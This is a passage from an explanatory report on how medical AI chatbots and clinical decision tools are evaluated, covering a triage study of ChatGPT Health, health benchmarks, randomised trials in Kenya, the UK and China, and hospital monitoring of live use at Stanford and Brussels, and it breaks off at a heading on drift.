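The confidence ratings would not have warned a user about wrong answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and that it did not predict which answers to the same case were right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also reports high stated confidence in all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency.

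### How much information 960 answers contain

The 16 answers to one case are about the same illness, and most of the details the team varied made little difference, so these answers contain much less information than answers about 16 different illnesses would. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per case and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. If ρ is 0, the answers are effectively independent, and if it is 1, all answers to a case are the same. With 16 answers per case and a ρ of 0.5, which is an illustrative value and not from the study, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. The 960 answers would then carry about as much information as 960 / 8.5 ≈ 113 independent ones.

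More repeats would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of answers per case would give only as much information as 60 / 0.5 = 120 independent answers.

The emergency figure is affected most, since it comes from only four cases and 64 answers. Under the same assumption, those answers carry as much information as seven or eight independent ones. If all 64 were independent, the margin of error around 52% would be about 12 percentage points either way. With seven or eight it is about 36 points, so the true rate for emergencies like these could be anywhere from 16% to 87%. The formula is crude with so few cases, but the assumed correlation is plausible. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 13, 15, 5 and 0 of its 16 answers to each of the four cases, which suggests a correlation of about 0.6. The calculation still understates the uncertainty, because it treats the four cases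 as separate when they involve only two patients.

Ramaswamy's team allowed for this clustering in its statistical tests. It conceded to the reviewers that the emergency sample was small, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. One clear failure shows that a product can fail, but estimating how often it fails takes many more cases. Fifty new emergencies with one answer each would have been far more informative than 16 versions of each of the four existing cases.

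### OpenAI's reply and a repeat on other models

OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study did not reflect normal use. Its spokesperson said ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics. OpenAI also said that such questions can change the assessment of risk, and that the product was still being improved and had a waiting list, according to Gizmodo.

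The objection about questions is reasonable, since the prompt forbade the model to ask any. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said its GPT-5 models ask more follow-up questions. Still, Ramaswamy's team expected ChatGPT Health to do no better in conversation, because real patients leave things out. Only trials with real users, the subject of the next section, can settle whether it would.

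In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much the prompt's format mattered. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 cases without the misleading remarks or obstacles to care. Most of these models were newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work. They used the original prompt and three variations. Some variations rewrote the case in a patient's own words, and some let the model answer freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the free answers, including their own, to letters.

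| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but emergency under-triage tripled between the first format and the third. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had been graded C. For the diabetic patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The scale has no level for "today", so the grading models often assigned a C. A doctor reviewed a sample of the answers and rated 20 of 23 as safe. Sixty percent of all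 free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggested the opposite. With a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro's team first concluded that natural conversation restores performance, but has since withdrawn that as a general claim. The format clearly affects the answers, but nobody can yet predict whether it will help or hurt a given model on a given case.

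Format does not explain everything, so the cause must lie at least partly in the product or its model. The six models chose the emergency department in all 12 of their answers when given the original prompt and the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health chose C for the same message, and under-triaged 13 of the 16 versions of that case.

The asthma case without measurements is harder to judge. The six models mostly chose C in every format, so they may share a weakness, or the doctors' label may be wrong. Ramaswamy's three doctors considered both asthma cases clear emergencies. The doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro's team did not agree that the emergency department was the only defensible choice. One doctor's disagreement is not enough to overrule the other three, but the 52% depends heavily on who is right, because 28 of the 33 errors concern this patient.

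Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers written in advance. This would address OpenAI's objection and still test every model on the same patient.

Later models still make triage errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. This study used different questions, so these figures don't measure how much the models have improved since January.

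### Benchmarks that score whole conversations

Multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model asks good questions or explains things clearly. OpenAI's benchmark, HealthBench, is meant to measure these skills as well. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most generated by models, and 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each conversation has its own rubric, or marking scheme, typically with about 11 criteria.

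*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A grading model (GPT-4 in that paper) decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%.

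Here is an invented rubric for a message from the asthma patient:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get emergency care now | +8 |
| Explains how to use the inhaler in the meantime | +5 |
| Asks about earlier hospital stays for asthma | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Says it is safe to wait until tomorrow | −6 |

A reply that covers the inhaler, asks about hospital stays and uses plain language, but never mentions emergency care, scores 12/20 (60%). A reply that only tells the patient, in plain language, to go to the emergency department scores 11/20 (55%), although it is the one that could save the patient's life. Averaging over thousands of conversations makes it even harder to see how many replies were dangerous. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) handles this better by scoring several aspects of a conversation from 1 to 5 and giving a 1 for certain critical errors,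 however good the rest is.

HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for the later o3, according to OpenAI. By November 2026 the benchmark had become less useful for comparing models. The InclusionMed Collaboration reran several health benchmarks on eight models for *InclusionMed* (2026) and dropped HealthBench because the models' scores on it barely differed.

The collaboration kept a newer OpenAI benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations based on clinicians' questions. Hicks and colleagues (2026), who created it, say that in about a third of the examples doctors deliberately tried to make a model fail. They also asked doctors to write their own replies, with unlimited time and access to the web. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for those doctors, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for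 Clinicians, a product that uses GPT-5.4. The 11-point gap between the product and the model it uses is a good reason to test products. The scores don't establish that the product is safer than a doctor, because OpenAI wrote the test, one of its models graded the doctors' replies, and the rubric rewards useful content without measuring harm to patients.

The InclusionMed collaboration's index averages scores from five benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 22 models with 49.1 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 48.9 each. On HealthBench Professional, the index's ten best models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. InclusionMed sorts benchmarks into nine categories by user and ability, but its five benchmarks cover only three of them. None of the three is for patients and the public, so the index is of little help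 to someone deciding whether to trust ChatGPT Health's advice about a symptom such as wheezing.

These benchmarks also do not measure what users do after getting a response. InclusionMed tests models outside the consumer apps, so it could not have detected the problem with the suicide banner, which is part of the ChatGPT Health product.

### A finding applies to one product on one date

Ramaswamy's team tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January, when the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, according to its log. The team tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January and told the reviewers that OpenAI might have changed the model in between. A change of model may therefore partly explain why ChatGPT Health recognised the stroke but missed the asthma. The paper came out six weeks after the main test. OpenAI has since released a new generation of models, beginning with the one announced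 in *GPT-6 Astra*, and users of ChatGPT Health could not choose their model even in January.

Companies can answer any published test by saying that the model has changed since. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed some of the concerns in a different study on the grounds that it had used an older version of ChatGPT that had since been corrected. That may well be true, but outsiders can check it only by running the test again.

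Triage advice can change a lot from one version of a model to the next. An older study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 on the same 37 emergency department patients. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 15 of them and ChatGPT 4.0 for 8, but ChatGPT 3.5 had triaged one of those 8 correctly.

Repeating the January test would take little work. The original took five people three days, and the team has released its prompts, answers and analysis code. But the published cases may be in later models' training data, so a repeat would need some new, unpublished ones, preferably emergencies. Testers should also record the date, the country, and the model if the product shows it. A regulator could start with the January cases but should not rely on the January percentages.

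## Trials that measure what happens when people use the model

Good advice from a model doesn't help someone who misreads or ignores it, and the model may not give good advice if the user leaves out an important symptom. Trusting a model too much is also dangerous, for example when a busy clinician copies a wrong dose into a patient's record. Tests with written cases, such as the ChatGPT Health study, can't detect these problems because researchers write the messages and grade the replies. To measure them, researchers have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't.

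### Members of the public with and without a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in a written scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they based their choice on. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

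The team, mostly from the University of Oxford, randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

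| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of answers and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

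Some of the loss happened because users told the models too little. The team read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the relevant information. Only seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. Even when a model named a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' own lists were hardly better, at 39%, so users apparently could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

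The models' lead over their users was much larger for naming conditions than for choosing what to do, and the choice of action matters more for safety. The models alone chose the right action only 56% of the time on average, and Llama 3's lead over its users on this task was not statistically significant. Participants were also paid £2.25 to role-play. Someone with a real headache has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be too frightened to do so. The control group could search the internet, so the results suggest that these chatbots were no better than what people already used, not that they were worse than no help.

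### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic to get the tool. The study included 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it, and excluded visits in which a patient saw officers from both groups.

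A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which officers had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored four areas of care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March.

| Area | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
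|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The error rates in the table follow from two published figures, the relative reduction and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. For treatment, the tool prevented one error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100 visits. If that is a 12.7% relative reduction, the original error rate was about 57%.

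Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement probably did not favour AI Consult, because the raters did not know which group they were judging. More seriously, the raters judged notes rather than patients. If the tool prompts an officer to write down a question they had asked anyway, the notes improve without any change in care. This might explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, but it is a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions that the raters also found.

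Penda also coached the officers who had the tool, so a clinic that only switches on the software should expect a smaller benefit. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda also ran AI Consult for the control group without showing the alerts, and found that officers with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers who never saw them. After Penda started coaching the officers with the tool and showing them how they ranked against colleagues, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in their group and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

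Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Penda's safety reports contained no cases of harm caused by the tool's advice.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, which had developed the tool. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could affect the error rates, but not how they could affect the choice of which results to emphasize. The abstract reports the fall in errors and the clinicians' praise but omits the patients' answers.

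### A second trial, with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the same network. The global health non-profit PATH sponsored the trial, and no author gave OpenAI as an affiliation. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure, which meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

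Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

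The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of patients in the AI group but 9% in the control group. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is reasonable, but the benefit is weak evidence for the tool because it appears only after adjustment and is still not statistically significant. The team estimates that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

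As in the earlier study, the tool improved the notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But the team found no difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

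*n* = 7.84 × *D* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and *D* is the design effect, here for patients of the same officer. Agweyu's team assumed a design effect of 1.5 and planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 3,500 patients per group for that, before any allowance for patients who drop out. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 16,000. Treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care", co-author Bilal Mateen told the reporters, whose story says a trial would need about 139,000 people.

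Earlier use of the tool may also have made the groups more alike. Penda's staff had access to an older version in 2024, and half of the officers had the new one until four days before the trial started. Korom's team had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and some officers in the trial's control group had probably learned to do the same.

### Too much trust and too little

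In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu's team reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked the older version for advice. Physicians judged 115 of the replies (7.8%) potentially harmful, and in 67 of those cases the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes. Follow-up found no harm to patients. The 67 cases may include officers who ignored the reply, because 37 of the 115 replies left out an important diagnosis, and an officer who independently missed the same diagnosis could appear to have followed the reply.

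Officers also ignored much good advice. The reviewers found 86% of the replies helpful, but officers changed nothing in 62% of visits. In the later trial, the expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the new version and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 of the alerts fully and 573 partly. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers in these clinics seem to have trusted the model too little more often than too much.

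The results depend heavily on who reviews the replies. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team had audited the older version and found nothing unsafe in the 99 replies it could assess. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, the chance that a random sample of 99 would contain none is about 3 in 10,000. Unless the tool had changed substantially, the two groups of reviewers must have used different standards.

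### Trials in China and with medical students

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, patients talked to the chatbot for about three and a half minutes, and it wrote a report for the doctor. The team randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or see the doctor without it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not. After allowing for the time they spent reading the reports, doctors saved about one minute per patient. Staff support made no significant difference.

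Patients who had used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with their doctor (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4). Doctors rated the chatbot's reports at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the control reports, but the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial detected no change in doctors' diagnoses, tests or treatments, which is some reassurance that they were not simply copying the chatbot. The trial therefore showed a benefit in time and convenience but gave no evidence of better medical decisions.

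People with medical training may benefit more from a model than the Oxford participants did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those using a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and 0%. The students worked on written cases, and they probably knew better than the public which details to give the model and which of its suggestions to believe.

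### What randomisation adds, and what can replace it

Random assignment makes groups similar on average in everything except the tool, including things that nobody measured. If Penda's officers had chosen whether to use AI Consult, the most conscientious might have adopted it first, and their patients might have done better anyway. Both Penda studies randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients assigned to care without it. But randomising 103 officers evens out differences much less well than randomising thousands of patients would.

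Health services often evaluate AI products without randomised trials. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* reviews 13 evaluations from a British funding programme that ran from 2020 to 2024, covering products such as software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke. Only two were planned as randomised trials. The rest were before-and-after studies, which compare results before and after a product is introduced. Some sites already had the product, and some projects did not want to delay introducing it. Before-and-after studies also made it easier to update products during the evaluation.

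The weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that other things can change at the same time as the product is introduced. One hospital trust was about to upgrade its patient records system, and the stroke software came with a new way for radiologists to view scans remotely. Some evaluators therefore added a similar site without the product for comparison. Suppose omitted allergies fall from 5% to 2% of discharge summaries at a hospital that introduces an AI assistant, and from 5% to 4% at a similar hospital that doesn't. The first rate fell by three percentage points and the second by one, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a fall of two points. This estimate is correct only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

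In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the product, and sites receive it in random order until all have it. Researchers can compare sites that have the product with sites still waiting in the same month, which separates its effect from seasonal changes. The design suits a health service that has already decided to introduce a product everywhere. But the last sites have to wait, which deterred some of the NHS projects. If the supplier updates the model during the rollout, the last sites may also receive a different version of the product from the first.

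### Why trials are out of date when they appear

| Study | Model | Data collected | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford user study | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Safety review of the older AI Consult | GPT-4o | July to September 2024 | March 2026 | 17 months |
| First Penda comparison | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
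| Penda trial with patient outcomes | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |

The study funded by OpenAI was the fastest of these, and its team posted it as a preprint. All four studies tested GPT-4o, but by April 2026 CAISI was already comparing new models with GPT-5.5. Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

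Some findings will probably last longer than others. The scores that models achieved without users are certainly out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users will do better too. A model that asks more questions could learn about symptoms that users leave out, but it might not help someone who receives several suggestions and picks the wrong one, or an officer who clicks past an alert during a busy shift.

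### Proposals for faster evaluation

NHS England advises allowing at least two years for an evaluation across several sites. Meanwhile, it plans to spend £10 billion over three years to roll out AI faster, including a triage tool in the NHS App, according to BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*. That tool would have to work for much the same public that struggled in the Oxford study.

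The Health Foundation, a British charity, wants "rapid evaluation of innovation in the health system at a mass scale", with results going back to the people who use each product. It has started with ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, which it is evaluating with an institute at the University of Cambridge. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, October 2026) describes the foundation's work with stakeholders on AI tools more broadly. *Fast tracked* (Fulop and Sherlaw-Johnson, 2023) defines rapid evaluation as robust evaluation carried out at speed with the people who deliver the service. The Health Foundation acknowledges in *Rethinking evaluation* that the right speed is unsettled. It also says that evaluations sometimes need repeating, which is especially true of products whose models keep changing.

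User studies are fairly easy to repeat. The Oxford team collected its data in eight weeks and paid participants roughly £3,000 in total. It submitted the paper more than six months later, and the journal took over five months to accept it. A developer or regulator could keep the scenarios and software ready, run the study on each major new model and publish the results immediately. The results would not be peer reviewed before publication, although reviewers could approve the method once, in advance.

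Replacing the human participants with a model is riskier. Bean's team repeated its experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios humans would find difficult to diagnose. Replacing the physician raters has worked better. In the first Penda study, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on history-taking slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. However, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. A rater model from the same company as the model giving the advice may also favour notes that follow that advice.

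A short study can understate or overstate a model's benefits. Korom's team would have found no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment if it had stopped after the first month. Agweyu's team would have reported a clear success if it had assessed only the notes, which takes less time than following patients for two weeks. Rare harms are the hardest to find quickly. Even the trial with 9,691 patients recorded only 33 deaths and hospital admissions, too few to show whether AI Consult makes them more or less likely.

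## Monitoring live use: logs, automated review and drift

A trial with thousands of patients can still miss a rare harm. A popular product reaches that many people within days or even minutes, and monitoring is a way to learn from their experience. A hospital records what the product does, reviews some of the records, has clinicians check the reviews, and finds out what happened to the patients. It also decides in advance who will act if the results get worse.

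Stanford Health Care in California has published more about monitoring live use than most hospitals. Its product, ChatEHR, lets staff ask a language model about a patient's entire medical record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the first three months after Stanford opened the chat interface to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. In that time, 1,075 people completed the training and became routine users.

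### What goes into the log

For each session, ChatEHR stores the parts of the patient record the user selected, every question and answer, any thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the response time and any errors. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides Stanford's monitoring into system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether its output is right) and impact (whether it benefits clinicians and patients).

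A failure of system integrity can look like a mistake by the model. For example, if laboratory results stop reaching the model, it may write a fluent summary without them. Stanford also runs seven automations, which use a model for a fixed task such as finding patients who may need hospice care. For these, staff periodically re-extract some patients' data and compare it with the original copy to see whether the data supply has changed.

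The log should also record which version of the model wrote each answer, because otherwise nobody can connect a wrong summary to an update. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, does this for its own chatbot.

### How many conversations to review

Clinicians cannot read every conversation, so hospitals take samples. Stanford analysed a 10% sample (1,649 of 16,427 conversations). A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often common errors occur, but it is a poor way to find rare ones.

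Suppose a dangerous error occurs with probability *p* in each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must equal 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs once in 10,000 uses, reviewers must check about 30,000 uses. A hospital that produces 200 discharge summaries a day would take 150 days to produce that many, and more than four years to review that many if it checked one in ten. At three minutes per summary, the checking would take 1,500 hours. Stanford's sample of 719 summaries gave a 95% chance of catching a given type of error only if that error occurred in at least one summary in 240.

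Reviewers find more errors per hour when they choose conversations likely to contain a problem, such as those with a thumbs-down or a mention of chest pain. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes measuring how much staff edit a model's drafts, and heavily edited drafts would also be worth reviewing. A targeted sample cannot show how common errors are, so a hospital also needs a random sample.

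### A model as the reviewer

The usual way to review more conversations is to have a second language model, or "model-as-judge", grade the first one's answers. Stanford's system cuts each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record that are closest to it in meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether those passages support every clinically relevant fact.

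With a second prompt, the system sorts the unsupported claims into hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. Here are the results:

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

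The total number of unsupported claims per summary fell from 2.49 to 2.33, but this could be chance, because the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors even if each claim occurred independently. A manual review during the pilot found that most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care.

The counts have three weaknesses. The judge is given only the retrieved passages, so it may label a true statement a hallucination if the supporting passage was not among them. Shah and colleagues also do not report how often clinicians agreed with the judge about individual claims. Finally, the judge grades the worst harm each summary could cause, from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but the paper does not report these grades, and the counts alone do not distinguish two wrong dates from two wrong doses.

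The method also cannot detect omissions because it checks only what the summary contains, so a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy would pass. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which describes another product reviewed by both people and a model, notes that conventional measures of text quality also miss omitted diagnoses.

Published error rates vary widely, so a hospital cannot use another hospital's rate as its own baseline. *CARE* (2026) cites omission rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in a study of individual patient encounters. It also cites hallucination rates from 1–2% to 42%, though the 42% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination.

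*CARE* proposes setting the judge's threshold with conformal methods, which calibrate it on documents that people have already checked. One part shows the clinician any sentences from the record that are probably important and missing from the summary, and limits the average share of true omissions that it fails to show. This would address the missed allergy directly. But the limit is guaranteed only if new documents resemble the checked ones, so the hospital would have to recalibrate when its patients or model changed.

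### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier screens one million conversations, of which 0.1% are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The classifier is still useful, because clinicians read 10,890 conversations instead of a million. But a reviewer who finds eleven false alarms for every real one may start dismissing flags too quickly, much as Penda's clinical officers left many red alerts unresolved.

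Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the classifier caught every dangerous conversation but its specificity stayed the same, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would cut the false alarms to 999 and make 47% of the flags correct.

The 100 missed conversations are harder to deal with because they make up only about one in 9,900 of the unflagged ones. By the 3/*p* rule, clinicians would have to read roughly 30,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It takes less work to plant known dangerous conversations among the real ones and count how many the classifier catches, although planted cases may be easier to recognise.

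### What users report

User ratings take little effort to collect, but few users give them (about 5% at Stanford). Ratings of patient-history summaries were 73% positive, even though the judge found two or more unsupported claims in half of all the summaries it checked. Many of those claims may have been harmless, or users may not have noticed them.

The Brussels hospital received even less feedback. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). After the hospital opened the chatbot to all staff, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations in about five months but rated less than 1% of answers. They left 190 ratings, of which 100 were negative. Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital cannot rely on ratings alone and suggest random sampling and automated detection.

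Comparing the two hospitals supports that conclusion. Doctors in the Brussels pilot used the chatbot for summaries in 142 conversations and reported one hallucination. At Stanford's rate, there would have been about 100. The hospitals used different models and different records, but a difference that large is probably due more to how each hospital looked for errors.

### Why the true answer arrives late or never

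The best check on a summary is what happens to the patient, but a hospital may not find out. In the discharge example, the allergic reaction comes two weeks later and another doctor treats it. If nobody prescribes penicillin, the error stays in the file and causes no harm that could reveal it. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that hospitals have traditionally relied on clinicians, patients and families to notice safety problems, and that the risks from AI are hard to detect this way.

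Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was correct. If a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) is about this problem. A written summary may have no single right answer, since two good doctors would summarise the same patient differently.

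Stanford mostly measures what staff do with the AI's output. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions that they gave feedback on, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were later referred to inpatient hospice care. These figures show that staff use the suggestions, but they don't measure whether patients benefit. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, linking AI use to deaths or readmissions takes time, data and expertise that most health systems have not paid for. Phoning patients is an alternative, but in the first Penda study fewer than four in ten answered.

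Another approach is to estimate the AI's reliability without knowing the correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* recommends a method that signals low confidence while a clinician is using the tool. It focuses mainly on radiology, where the AI usually answers a narrow question, so adapting the method to free text would take more work.

### Drift and how to detect it

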